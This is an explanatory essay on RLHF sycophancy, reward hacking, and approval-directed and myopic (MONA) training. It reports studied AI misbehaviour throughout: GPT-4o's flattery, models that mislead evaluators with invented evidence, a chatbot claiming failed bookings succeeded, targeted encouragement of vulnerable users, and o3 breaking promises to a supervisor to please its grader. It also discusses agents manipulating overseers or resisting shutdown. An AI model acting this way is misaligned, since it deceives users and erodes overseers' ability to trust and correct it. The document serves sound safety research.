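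Testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI launched it because users approved of it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The test of this model therefore measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups could do well in it without giving good advice.

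By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first account, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

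### How a small bias becomes a habit

Accidental presses of the wrong button would mostly cancel out over millions of ratings, but users' shared liking for agreement doesn't. More ratings only allow the reward model to learn this preference more precisely, and reinforcement learning then searches for replies that exploit it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a change in the mix of signals can tip the balance. A user writes that she will quit her job tomorrow to sell candles. One reply asks about her savings, and another calls the plan brave. The primary signal scores the question 1.0 and the praise 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 1.0. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal $1-w$, the question wins as long as

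$$0.4\,(1-w) > 0.5\,w,$$

which holds until $w$ reaches about 0.44. At $w = 0.5$ the praise leads by only 0.05.

That lead can be enough to make praise common, even if no user strongly prefers flattery. If the RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, with $\beta = 0.01$, a lead of 0.05 multiplies the odds of praise by $e^{0.05/0.01}$, or about 148. A model that praised such plans 3% of the time before would then praise them 82% of the time.

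Researchers already knew that people like being agreed with. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants from different developers. They also found that, in the human comparisons used for training, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

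A second kind of error comes from the reward model, which imitates the human judge imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let a large reward model play the part of the human, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising. The score from the large model rose at first, then fell. When the method was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed the curve

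$$d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and further optimisation makes the answers worse.

Better reward models reduce this second error, but they can't correct mistakes in the human judgments they learn from. A model that perfectly predicted which replies users would give a thumbs-up would still have rewarded GPT-4o for flattery.

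### More convincing, but no more correct

A wrong answer with a persuasive argument is harder to notice than flattery, and the best-known experiment on it is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both models first learned from demonstrations and then from a reward that imitated human judgement. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check code with a few simple tests.

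Wen and colleagues then paid people to judge the outputs, with a bonus for being right. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The models became barely more correct, but people approved of their outputs more often and accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF |
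|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

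Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The training program cut each text to its first few hundred tokens, although the texts averaged about 5,000. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the text, so it could only judge how good an argument sounded. The language model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly.

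Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full texts, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't be its only cause.

An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2025), includes a reply from Wen's group. The group says that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that it deliberately withheld the text from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long document either.

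The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It does show what can happen when a judge lacks the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, which will matter more as models take on work that people find hard to check. The programming result is somewhat stronger evidence, although about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut there too. Nobody has repeated that experiment with the fault corrected, or either study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and these models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

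### Learning which users to flatter

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had helped lead a study of this incentive in the setting closest to GPT-4o's. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round, the model held conversations and then learned from the ratings.

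The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings:

- Users with a problem such as drug use wanted encouragement to continue, and the model learned to give it.
- Users who asked about politics got strong agreement, however extreme their views were.
- Users who were unsure about doing something harmful heard less about its dangers, because in the simulation those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards.
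- Users who wanted to book a trip never saw that the booking tool had failed. The model told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues concede that most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. They therefore made only some of the simulated users vulnerable and gave the model hints about each user's character. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This would barely affect an average over all users. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

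The users were programs, and Williams and colleagues designed the settings to make this kind of failure possible, so we can't infer from the study how often it happens in practice. But the study does show that a model can become sycophantic without planning ahead. In the conversations about drugs and politics, the model gave a single reply and was rated immediately. Myopic training, including the MONA method, removes the incentive to prepare for later rewards, but it doesn't remove the incentive to flatter when flattery is rewarded immediately.

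### Serving the grader

A sycophantic model may have picked up a habit of praising people because praise earned a high score. It might instead have learned that it is being scored, and try to work out what the scorer rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is difficult to detect because a model that serves its grader and a model that serves its developers behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

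A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number and answered 4. A stray block of data in the prompt had mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers.

Such clues in a prompt make a poor test because a capable model may infer that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, not how any AI system behaved. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead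 of the users'.

The researchers applied this method to four stages of a single o3 training run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed much less over the run. This suggests that training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

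The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that its task required. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
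|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its promise. A model could therefore do well on an ordinary honesty test just because it expects honesty to score well.

The method also identified models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and in another from 2 to 15. It worked less well on a model deliberately trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader's preference on three of four tests. The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, where the grader is a program rather than a person. It is good evidence that training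 for a score can teach a model to aim for what the grader prefers, but it doesn't show that this happened to GPT-4o, which could have learned to flatter without any concept of a grader.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the underlying worry is training that rewards high scores instead of genuine help.

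### Better raters, other signals and less optimisation

One response is to find better judges. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that users had not objected to, and Wen and colleagues' models misled people less when the reward reflected whether their answers were actually correct. But expert judgement is expensive, and an expert with ten minutes can still miss a well-hidden error. Williams and colleagues used language models as additional judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model being trained learned subtler manipulation that the judges missed.

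Developers can also combine approval with other signals, so that a reply has to be correct and safe as well as popular. OpenAI was already doing this in April 2025. The combination protects against flattery only while the other signals outweigh the reward for flattery, and each new signal changes the balance. When Williams and colleagues added safety examples to their training, the model did better on safety tests, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined.

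Penalising drift from the starting model more strongly, or ending training earlier, limits how far a model can exploit its judge. In the candle example, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 would leave praise at about 5% instead of 82%. But both measures also hold back improvements that people want, and stopping early may not help much if the bad behaviour is easy to find, as it was for Williams and colleagues' model.

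### Judging after the consequences

Another option is to change when people rate the chatbot's advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that her prediction depends on what the chatbot has just told her. The chatbot can therefore get a higher rating by making her expect a better outcome. For example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings may tell a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution that two of the three on sale have it, when none does.

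In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the shopper does next and what results. For instance, she buys the television and discovers that it isn't 8K. The judge rates the conversation only after seeing this outcome. The simulated outcome depends on the product's real features and not on the chatbot's description of them, so exaggerating no longer improves the chatbot's rating. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't bias it in its own favour through what it tells the shopper.

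Liang and colleagues trained chatbots both ways, with a language model as the judge. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to shoppers fell. They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. The measure of benefit was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

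| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. An A/B test based on immediate ratings, like the one OpenAI relied on, would have shown no clear advantage for the honest one.

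The chatbot is still trained on a judge's verdict on its advice, but the judge no longer has to do all the forecasting that myopic training usually requires. This is easiest with shopping, where a table lists every product's features and buyers soon find out whether they chose well. There is no such table for the woman with the candles, whose decision might take years to play out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events will need more adaptable simulations.

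### What demonstrations would have done

If OpenAI had trained the update only on demonstrations, the model would have copied whatever flattery they contained. If 3% of the risky plans in them received praise, the model would have praised roughly 3% of such plans. Imitation training would not have rewarded it for raising that rate to 82%, or for finding a kind of compliment that no demonstrator had thought of.

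Wen and colleagues' experiment partly shows this difference, since their models learned from demonstrations before RLHF. Before RLHF, the models also chose wrong answers and invented evidence for them. But their evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and they sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, so people caught them more often. Learning from demonstrations had given the models less practice at convincing a judge than RLHF later did.

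If OpenAI had used demonstrations instead, it would also have lost the useful part of its users' feedback. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and developers cannot tell from a collection of good replies which of the model's own replies annoyed people.

Imitation doesn't protect a model from learning flattery if user approval decides which examples it copies. A developer might collect a chatbot's replies, keep those with a thumbs-up and fine-tune the next version on them. The model only imitates in each round, but the selection favours flattery, so over several rounds it moves towards whatever users reward. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues tried a variant of expert iteration, a method of this type, and got results similar to those of their main method.

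## The approval-directed agent: choosing actions by their expected rating

In December 2014, Paul Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* proposed an agent that chooses actions by the rating a person would give them after thinking at length. This is a more considered kind of approval than the immediate user feedback that GPT-4o partly learned from more than ten years later. Most work on AI safety at the time assumed that capable machines would pursue goals, and focused on how to give them acceptable ones. Christiano asked whether a machine could be just as useful without choosing its actions for the sake of a goal. The essay reports no experiments and its arguments are informal, but it became a starting point for the later debate about short-sighted training.

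### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's example has a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action, from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a = \arg\max_a \, \mathbb{E}[V(a)]$$

Here $V(a)$ is Hugh's considered rating of action $a$. TAMER's agents followed the same kind of rule, but they predicted key presses that a trainer made while watching. Hugh's rating is hypothetical, and he usually doesn't give it.

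A goal-directed agent starts from an outcome Hugh would like and looks for actions that bring it about. Suppose Hugh wants his company to receive fewer complaints. A goal-directed assistant might achieve this by removing the complaints form from the website. Arthur would predict a low rating for this plan and do something else.

The drawback is that Arthur can't use ideas that Hugh would reject. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good, which are not always the best ones. He won't play a winning sacrifice if Hugh would still think it a blunder after hours of study. If Hugh is the stronger player, Arthur may fail to predict which move Hugh would prefer. The weaker of the two therefore limits the quality of Arthur's decisions.

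Hugh can still gain a lot from such an agent. He doesn't have to rate anything himself, so many Arthurs can work for him while he does something else. Arthur can predict the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought, with help from computers and assistants, even for a decision Hugh would normally make in seconds. The ratings can also apply to very small steps. If Hugh rates which lines of play a chess program should explore next, instead of its final moves, billions of sensible small decisions could add up to a player much better than Hugh.

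About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano added that rating an action takes far less knowledge than rating an outcome. To say how good a whole future is, Hugh might have to evaluate billions of years of a civilisation he would find utterly alien. He only needs to know what Arthur knows to rate an action well enough to guide him. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and Arthur's evidence makes box A the better bet. If Hugh considers the same evidence for at least as long as Arthur does, he will rate opening box A more highly. Arthur then does as well by predicting Hugh's opinion as by predicting where the diamond is. Knowing what Arthur knows is still a demanding condition, because a capable agent may know a great deal that Hugh can't absorb in a few hours.

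### Mistakes that stay small

Christiano expected an approval-directed agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and would rate actions only superficially, Arthur, the agent, will do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because it has a reason to hide the error: if Hugh found it, he would change the goal, and the agent would fail to achieve the old one. Arthur has no reason to hide its mistakes unless Hugh would approve of hiding them.

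The same applies to switching Arthur off. Suppose Hugh tells him to shut down, but Arthur believes he would be more useful running. If Hugh would rate shutting down most highly, Arthur shuts down, because he has no goal to defend. *Act based agents*, another of Christiano's essays, adds that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed.

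Designers also have less to settle in advance. A powerful agent with a fixed goal might never correct a mistake in that goal, or in how it reasons about infinities or tiny probabilities. An approval-directed agent handles these questions as they arise, in whatever way Hugh would approve of. Hugh can also rate a change to Arthur's design or the choice of a new overseer, like any other action.

The argument about graceful failure is strongest when Hugh's mistakes come from laziness or ignorance. GPT-4o's flattery appealed to a bias its users shared, but it was easy to see. An overseer whose errors favour actions that look good and hide their own flaws would have no such visible sign that something was wrong.

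### The bridge

Arthur's decisions also depend on how Hugh uses the scale. Suppose Arthur has to cross a river. He thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but he also thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that is really best and 0 to any other, Arthur expects a 1 for driving in 99 cases out of 100. Under a different rating rule, he takes a detour instead:

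| Hugh's rating rule | Expected rating for driving | Expected rating for a detour | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for any other | 0.99 | 0.01 | Drive |
| 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse, 0.995 for a detour | 0.99 | 0.995 | Detour |

Under the first rule, a fatal crash and a wasted half hour both score 0, so Arthur only considers which action is more likely to be best. Under the second, an unnecessary detour lowers his score by 0.005 points and a collapse lowers it by 0.995, which is 199 times as much, so he will drive only if he thinks the chance of a collapse is below 0.5%.

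Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to judge the decision by what Arthur knew. Driving then gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, even if Hugh can see that it would have held. Christiano recommends using both remedies, and both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur was thinking. He also suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes require Arthur to ask the real Hugh even when Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur also asks when he only thinks he knows it.

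Demonstrations would not have solved this problem. Hugh would have driven over sound bridges and avoided weak ones. Arthur can't tell them apart, so he would have learned that Hugh crosses 99% of the bridges that look like this one, and would have done the same. Hugh's driving shows which action he preferred each time, but not how much worse a collapse is than a detour.

### Reviewing a few actions at random

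An agent that consults an imaginary Hugh is hard to program. In 2014 Christiano sketched a version that learns from examples, in which Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, even long afterwards, and Arthur predicts what Hugh would enter. *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a more definite procedure with two learning programs, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases, chosen at random, the system simply carries it out.
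2. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system carries out the action and B scores 0.
3. If B does, a human operator examines the proposal with the help of other approval-directed agents. She gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and B a score of +1 or −1 for the challenge.
4. The system discards the proposal, and A makes a new one.

A shorter outline in the same essay leaves out B and has the operator score a small random share of actions on a scale from −1 to 1.

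B does best to challenge whenever it thinks the operator is more likely than not to agree. If the operator agrees with probability $p$, a challenge has an expected score of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is above 0 when $p$ exceeds one half. If B challenges a tenth of the proposals it sees, the operator reviews only one action in a thousand.

A makes its proposal before the random draw, and only scored proposals affect its training, so it learns to act as if each proposal will be scored. The operator scores a proposal before anyone carries it out, so the score can't depend on the action's actual effects. If A proposes sending her a large sum of money, for example, receiving the money can't raise the score.

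Christiano stressed that a programmer could write this code immediately, although it would not perform well in most fields without better learning algorithms. He set a demanding standard for success: if developers can build an AI system that designs a rocket because that is the best way to make paperclips, they should also be able to build an approval-directed system that designs the rocket, costs not much more, and has no side effects that the operator would object to.

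### What worried Christiano

The operator has to read a description of each proposal she scores, and A learns to produce proposals that score well. *Abstract approval-direction* warns that seeing such a proposal could distort her judgement, and notes that some researchers consider this a fatal flaw. Christiano distinguishes attacks that others can correct from those they can't. If A deceives the operator, B or another assistant may be able to expose it, but if A's proposal contains a threat, or takes over her computer and registers her approval, she may never hear from B.

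He originally included a safeguard, a slightly less capable program that filtered what A and B showed the operator. He removed it after concluding that the more capable programs might find ways to communicate with the filter, so its limitations did not guarantee safety. In the version that learns from examples, someone other than Hugh might also enter ratings.

Some actions are hard to justify. Developers can train a program to fly a drone by scoring how well it flies, but it would be much harder to train one that also explains to an operator why a motor adjustment is right at a given moment. Without such explanations, the operator can't tell good adjustments from bad ones, so her approval gives the program little to learn from.

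Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether goals would reappear inside the agent. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and he might perform a calculation because it helps him predict them, which is already a small piece of goal-directed behaviour. A program that is very good at finding highly rated actions may also find actions that Hugh rates too highly because he doesn't understand them.

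His answer was to let Hugh's approval guide Arthur's internal steps as well. Hugh would disapprove of a search for weaknesses in his judgement, so Arthur would not start one. This can't apply to every operation, because a computer has to move data before it can work out what Hugh would approve of. The approach also requires some way to inspect and rate what happens inside the program.

Christiano initially doubted that black-box search could produce approval-directed agents, but later decided that it probably could. In black-box search, developers try many possible programs and keep those that behave best, without understanding how they work. This matters because neural networks are usually trained by a search of this kind, which adjusts their internal numbers until the output improves. He also considered training the system to copy a person rather than seek her approval, which might make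 manipulation less likely but would be difficult for tasks that people do badly.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

By 2020, several proposals for safe AI relied on myopic training, with the discount factor γ set to 0 and approval as the score. That year, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that this approach has serious drawbacks and no major benefit.

The drawback is that the supervisor has to foresee the results of each action. The Go program AlphaGo could learn from whether it won. Ngo wrote that people would have needed years or decades longer to train it if they had first had to know how good each move was. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that this was a serious handicap. But he replied that nobody can wait 100 years to score an action, so someone has to predict the long-term effects anyway. He preferred to leave this to a person, perhaps with the agent's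 help, until there was some other reason to trust the agent's choices.

The supervisor could also watch how a whole series of actions turns out before rating each one. Ngo called this semi-myopia, because γ is still 0 but the ratings reflect real consequences. This makes the supervisor's job easier, but it also makes manipulation more rewarding. If an agent spends ten steps winning her over, she may approve of all ten in hindsight, and training will reinforce them all.

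Ngo pointed out that short-sighted training doesn't have to produce short-sighted thinking. Suppose a chess master rates each move by how much it improves the chances of winning. A program trained on those ratings at $\gamma = 0$ never receives credit for a later move. But it can predict the ratings best by working out what will happen several moves ahead, just like a program trained to win. Shah agreed, and did not count short-sighted thinking among the main benefits of myopic training.

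### Turning ratings into rewards

Ngo supported his case with a formula that turns any set of ratings into rewards for a far-sighted learner. If $M(s,a)$ is the supervisor's rating of action $a$ in state $s$, and the action leads to state $s'$, the reward is

$$r = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

The last term is the highest rating available in the next state. If an action has a rating of 5, the best action after it has a rating of 6, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is $5 - 0.9 \times 6 = -0.4$. This looks like a punishment for a good action, but a far-sighted learner also counts what comes next, and $-0.4 + 0.9 \times 6$ is 5 again. Here is the same calculation for two possible actions:

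| Action | Rating | Best rating in the next state | Converted reward | Value to a far-sighted learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 6 | −0.4 | 5 |
| Right | 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 4 |

A short-sighted learner compares the ratings and goes left. A far-sighted learner with the converted rewards also goes left, although going right has the higher immediate reward. In reinforcement learning terms, the ratings are the optimal action values, $Q^*$, for the converted rewards.

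Simply adding up the ratings can instead create a positive circuit, like the one that trapped the robot in the earlier example at $\gamma = 0.99$. The robot was rated +1 for a step forward and −0.2 for a step back. After conversion, a step forward earns $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a step back earns $-0.2 - 0.99 = -1.19$, and the last step still earns 1 because nothing follows it. Walking back and forth now loses more than a point per round, so the robot goes to its goal. The conversion removes the reason to seek out places with high ratings because it deducts those ratings in advance.

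The formula proves that the discount factor alone doesn't determine whether the best behaviour is safe, because for any approval-trained agent there is a far-sighted agent with the same best behaviour.

Being able to convert approval ratings into a reward doesn't prove that the rewards people actually write are as safe as their approval. The converted reward has to be calculated from the ratings, and nobody would think of writing it down. One participant in the debate objected that the argument proves too much. An agent that picks the action with the highest random number also maximises some reward function, but nobody would conclude from this that it will try to gain power.

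The two kinds of training also differ in how practical they are, even though the formula can convert ratings into rewards. The supervisor has already worked out how much each action contributes to later success, so Shah saw no point in converting the supervisor's ratings into rewards from which the learner has to work this out again. The conversion also requires finding the highest rating in every next state, which is hard when there are very many actions.

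Finally, the equivalence fails if the learner can interfere with its own training, as Ngo acknowledged. Suppose a learner could overwrite its score in certain states. Far-sighted training would reward it for reaching those states, while myopic training would only reward it for overwriting the score once it was there. Ngo thought in 2020 that a learner was very unlikely to discover such an opportunity by accident if its developers took basic precautions.

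### Shah's reply: which errors are worse

Shah's main argument for myopic training was that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour worthwhile for an agent, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Most simple rewards give a capable agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its goal. Approval gives it these reasons only if the person rating it thinks such actions are right. He gave the example of a program that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because this earned points, which a person rating each action would not have approved of.

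Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. He argued that if a supervisor approves of whatever she expects to lead to more berries, she will also approve of gaining power, because power helps with collecting berries. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo said that if she was watching closely enough to notice this, she could equally well punish it with a negative reward. Shah responded that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards, and cited the COACH paper.

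They also disagreed about manipulation. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, with a supervisor who rates each paragraph immediately. The agent plans to fill the novel with pro-AI propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph is a good start, the supervisor has to predict the rest. If she predicts it in detail, she in effect reads the propaganda, which may persuade her to rate the paragraph more highly. If she can't predict it in that much detail, she also can't reward plans that depend on details, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them.

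Shah and Ngo came to agree that their main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they often can. Most people reject killing one person to save five with his organs, and Shah doubted that they reach this view by predicting outcomes. Ngo thought such judgments would not be enough to train agents that invent new strategies, because people have no habits or rules for actions that nobody has tried. Shah expected the overseer, with AI help, to be more capable than the agent, and so to understand strategies that an unaided person would not.

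Knox and Stone's experiments support Shah's view on simple tasks, since their trainers' excessive praise did little harm at $\gamma = 0$. But those trainers knew the way through the maze, so the experiments provide little evidence about Ngo's harder case, in which the agent has to find something its supervisor doesn't know.

### Short-sighted training is not short-sighted thinking

Some researchers care more about how an agent thinks than about how developers train it. They hope that an agent with no interest in later rewards would never behave well in training just to be free to act differently afterwards. *Open Problems with Myopia* explains why this hope may fail.

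The essay describes a button that gives the agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode would normally press it. But if it knows that the agent in the previous episode reasoned the same way, it can infer from its own decision to press that its predecessor pressed too, which leaves it with $1 - 10 = -9$ points. If it decides not to press, its predecessor probably didn't either, and it ends up with 0. It may therefore give up a point now, to its successor's benefit, even though its objective covers only one episode.

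Selecting among models can also favour long-term behaviour. *Non-myopia stories* imagines 100 stamp-collecting programs. Every ten days, training adjusts each program according to its recent results, and every 50 days the developers replace the 50 worst programs with copies of the 50 best. The replacement favours programs that prepare for later periods, even though the adjustments favour those that do well within ten days. The essay cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which adding an outer loop of this kind sometimes produced far-sighted behaviour. A company that trains its models myopically but keeps whichever version has performed best over several months might unintentionally produce the same effect.

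*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), with Shah as senior author, makes a correspondingly limited claim. Its myopic method stops training from rewarding long-term plans, but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't make them.

*Open Problems with Myopia* considers separating the approval from the action, so that the action can't influence the overseer who judges it. Complete separation is impossible because she has to learn something about an action to judge it, and whatever she learns affects her. In Ngo's example, an overseer who never sees the propaganda can't be persuaded by it, but she is less able to tell what the novel will do to its readers. If she disapproves whenever she is unsure, the agent can take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

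### An overseer inside the agent

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revisited Christiano's idea in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*. Following Abram Demski, he distinguishes between an agent that tries to win a person's approval in the future and one that lets the person as she is now judge its plans. If brainwashing her would make her approve of everything, the first agent has a reason to brainwash her, while the second would reject the plan because she now disapproves of being brainwashed.

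Byrnes thinks that people sometimes work like the second agent. A man who admires an honest friend may take pride in his own honesty. He would love his friend's praise, but he doesn't want to get it by lying about how honest he is, even if he is sure the lie would succeed. When he considers lying, he imagines how appalled his friend would be by the plan, and this puts him off. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a generally intelligent mind can have this kind of motivation, though he has no method for building it into a machine.

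Byrnes names two obstacles. The first is that the overseer can't inspect the billions or trillions of plans a capable agent would consider, many of them in a form she couldn't read. The agent therefore needs a learned model to judge plans in her place, and nobody knows what will happen when the model's judgements differ from hers. The second is that the model is also limited by what she knows. If the agent is inventing a new technology, its best idea may depend on concepts she has never heard of, and her imagined approval then can't show whether the idea is good. Christiano's answer was to give the overseer AI assistants and make her more capable as the agent improves, but Byrnes does not expect this to work.

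## MONA: experiments with short-sighted training and far-sighted approval

Christiano's approval-directed agent remained mostly theoretical for ten years. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned it into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and tested it on language models. An overseer forecasts how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. Training then reinforces the action according to that forecast and its immediate reward, ignoring all later rewards. Google DeepMind (2025) called the work the first to demonstrate that short-term optimisation has safety benefits in language models.

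MONA is designed to prevent misbehaviour that the overseer wouldn't notice. Developers usually patch reward hacking after they see it, by changing the reward so that it no longer rewards the undesirable behaviour. This can't work if nobody can tell that the behaviour is bad, and reinforcement learning can find strategies that even experts don't understand, as it did in Go. One remedy is to help the overseer understand more. MONA's approach is to try to limit the agent to strategies the overseer already understands.

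### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. GPT-4o's flattery is an example, and MONA does not prevent this kind of hacking. In multi-step reward hacking, the high return requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, a student who writes her own exam can set trivial questions and then answer them all correctly, but setting them earns her nothing until she takes the exam.

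Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks more dangerous than single-step ones. An agent with several steps has more ways to cheat, and it can use the early steps to interfere with the checks on the later ones. It can also move gradually into situations that no human has seen, where the overseer has little idea what a good action looks like.

MONA chooses the action that maximises the sum of two terms:

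$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left[r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The discount factor γ is 0, as in TAMER. This takes only a small change to the training program, which cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to the reward, and runs the usual algorithm.

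Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. These invented scores show how the two methods differ:

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it compares the totals. MONA compares 0.09 for varied tests with 0.08 for trivial ones, so it favours varied tests. The overseer doesn't need to realise that trivial tests make a later cheat possible, as long as she scores them slightly lower. If she scored them higher, MONA would reinforce them too.

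### What the agent gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about incentives. In a diagram whose arrows show what affects what, an agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a score that counts in its training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval for the present action. The action still affects what happens later, but the agent gains nothing in training by steering those later effects.

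The agent does gain from influencing the approval, so it still has an incentive to make an action look better than it is.

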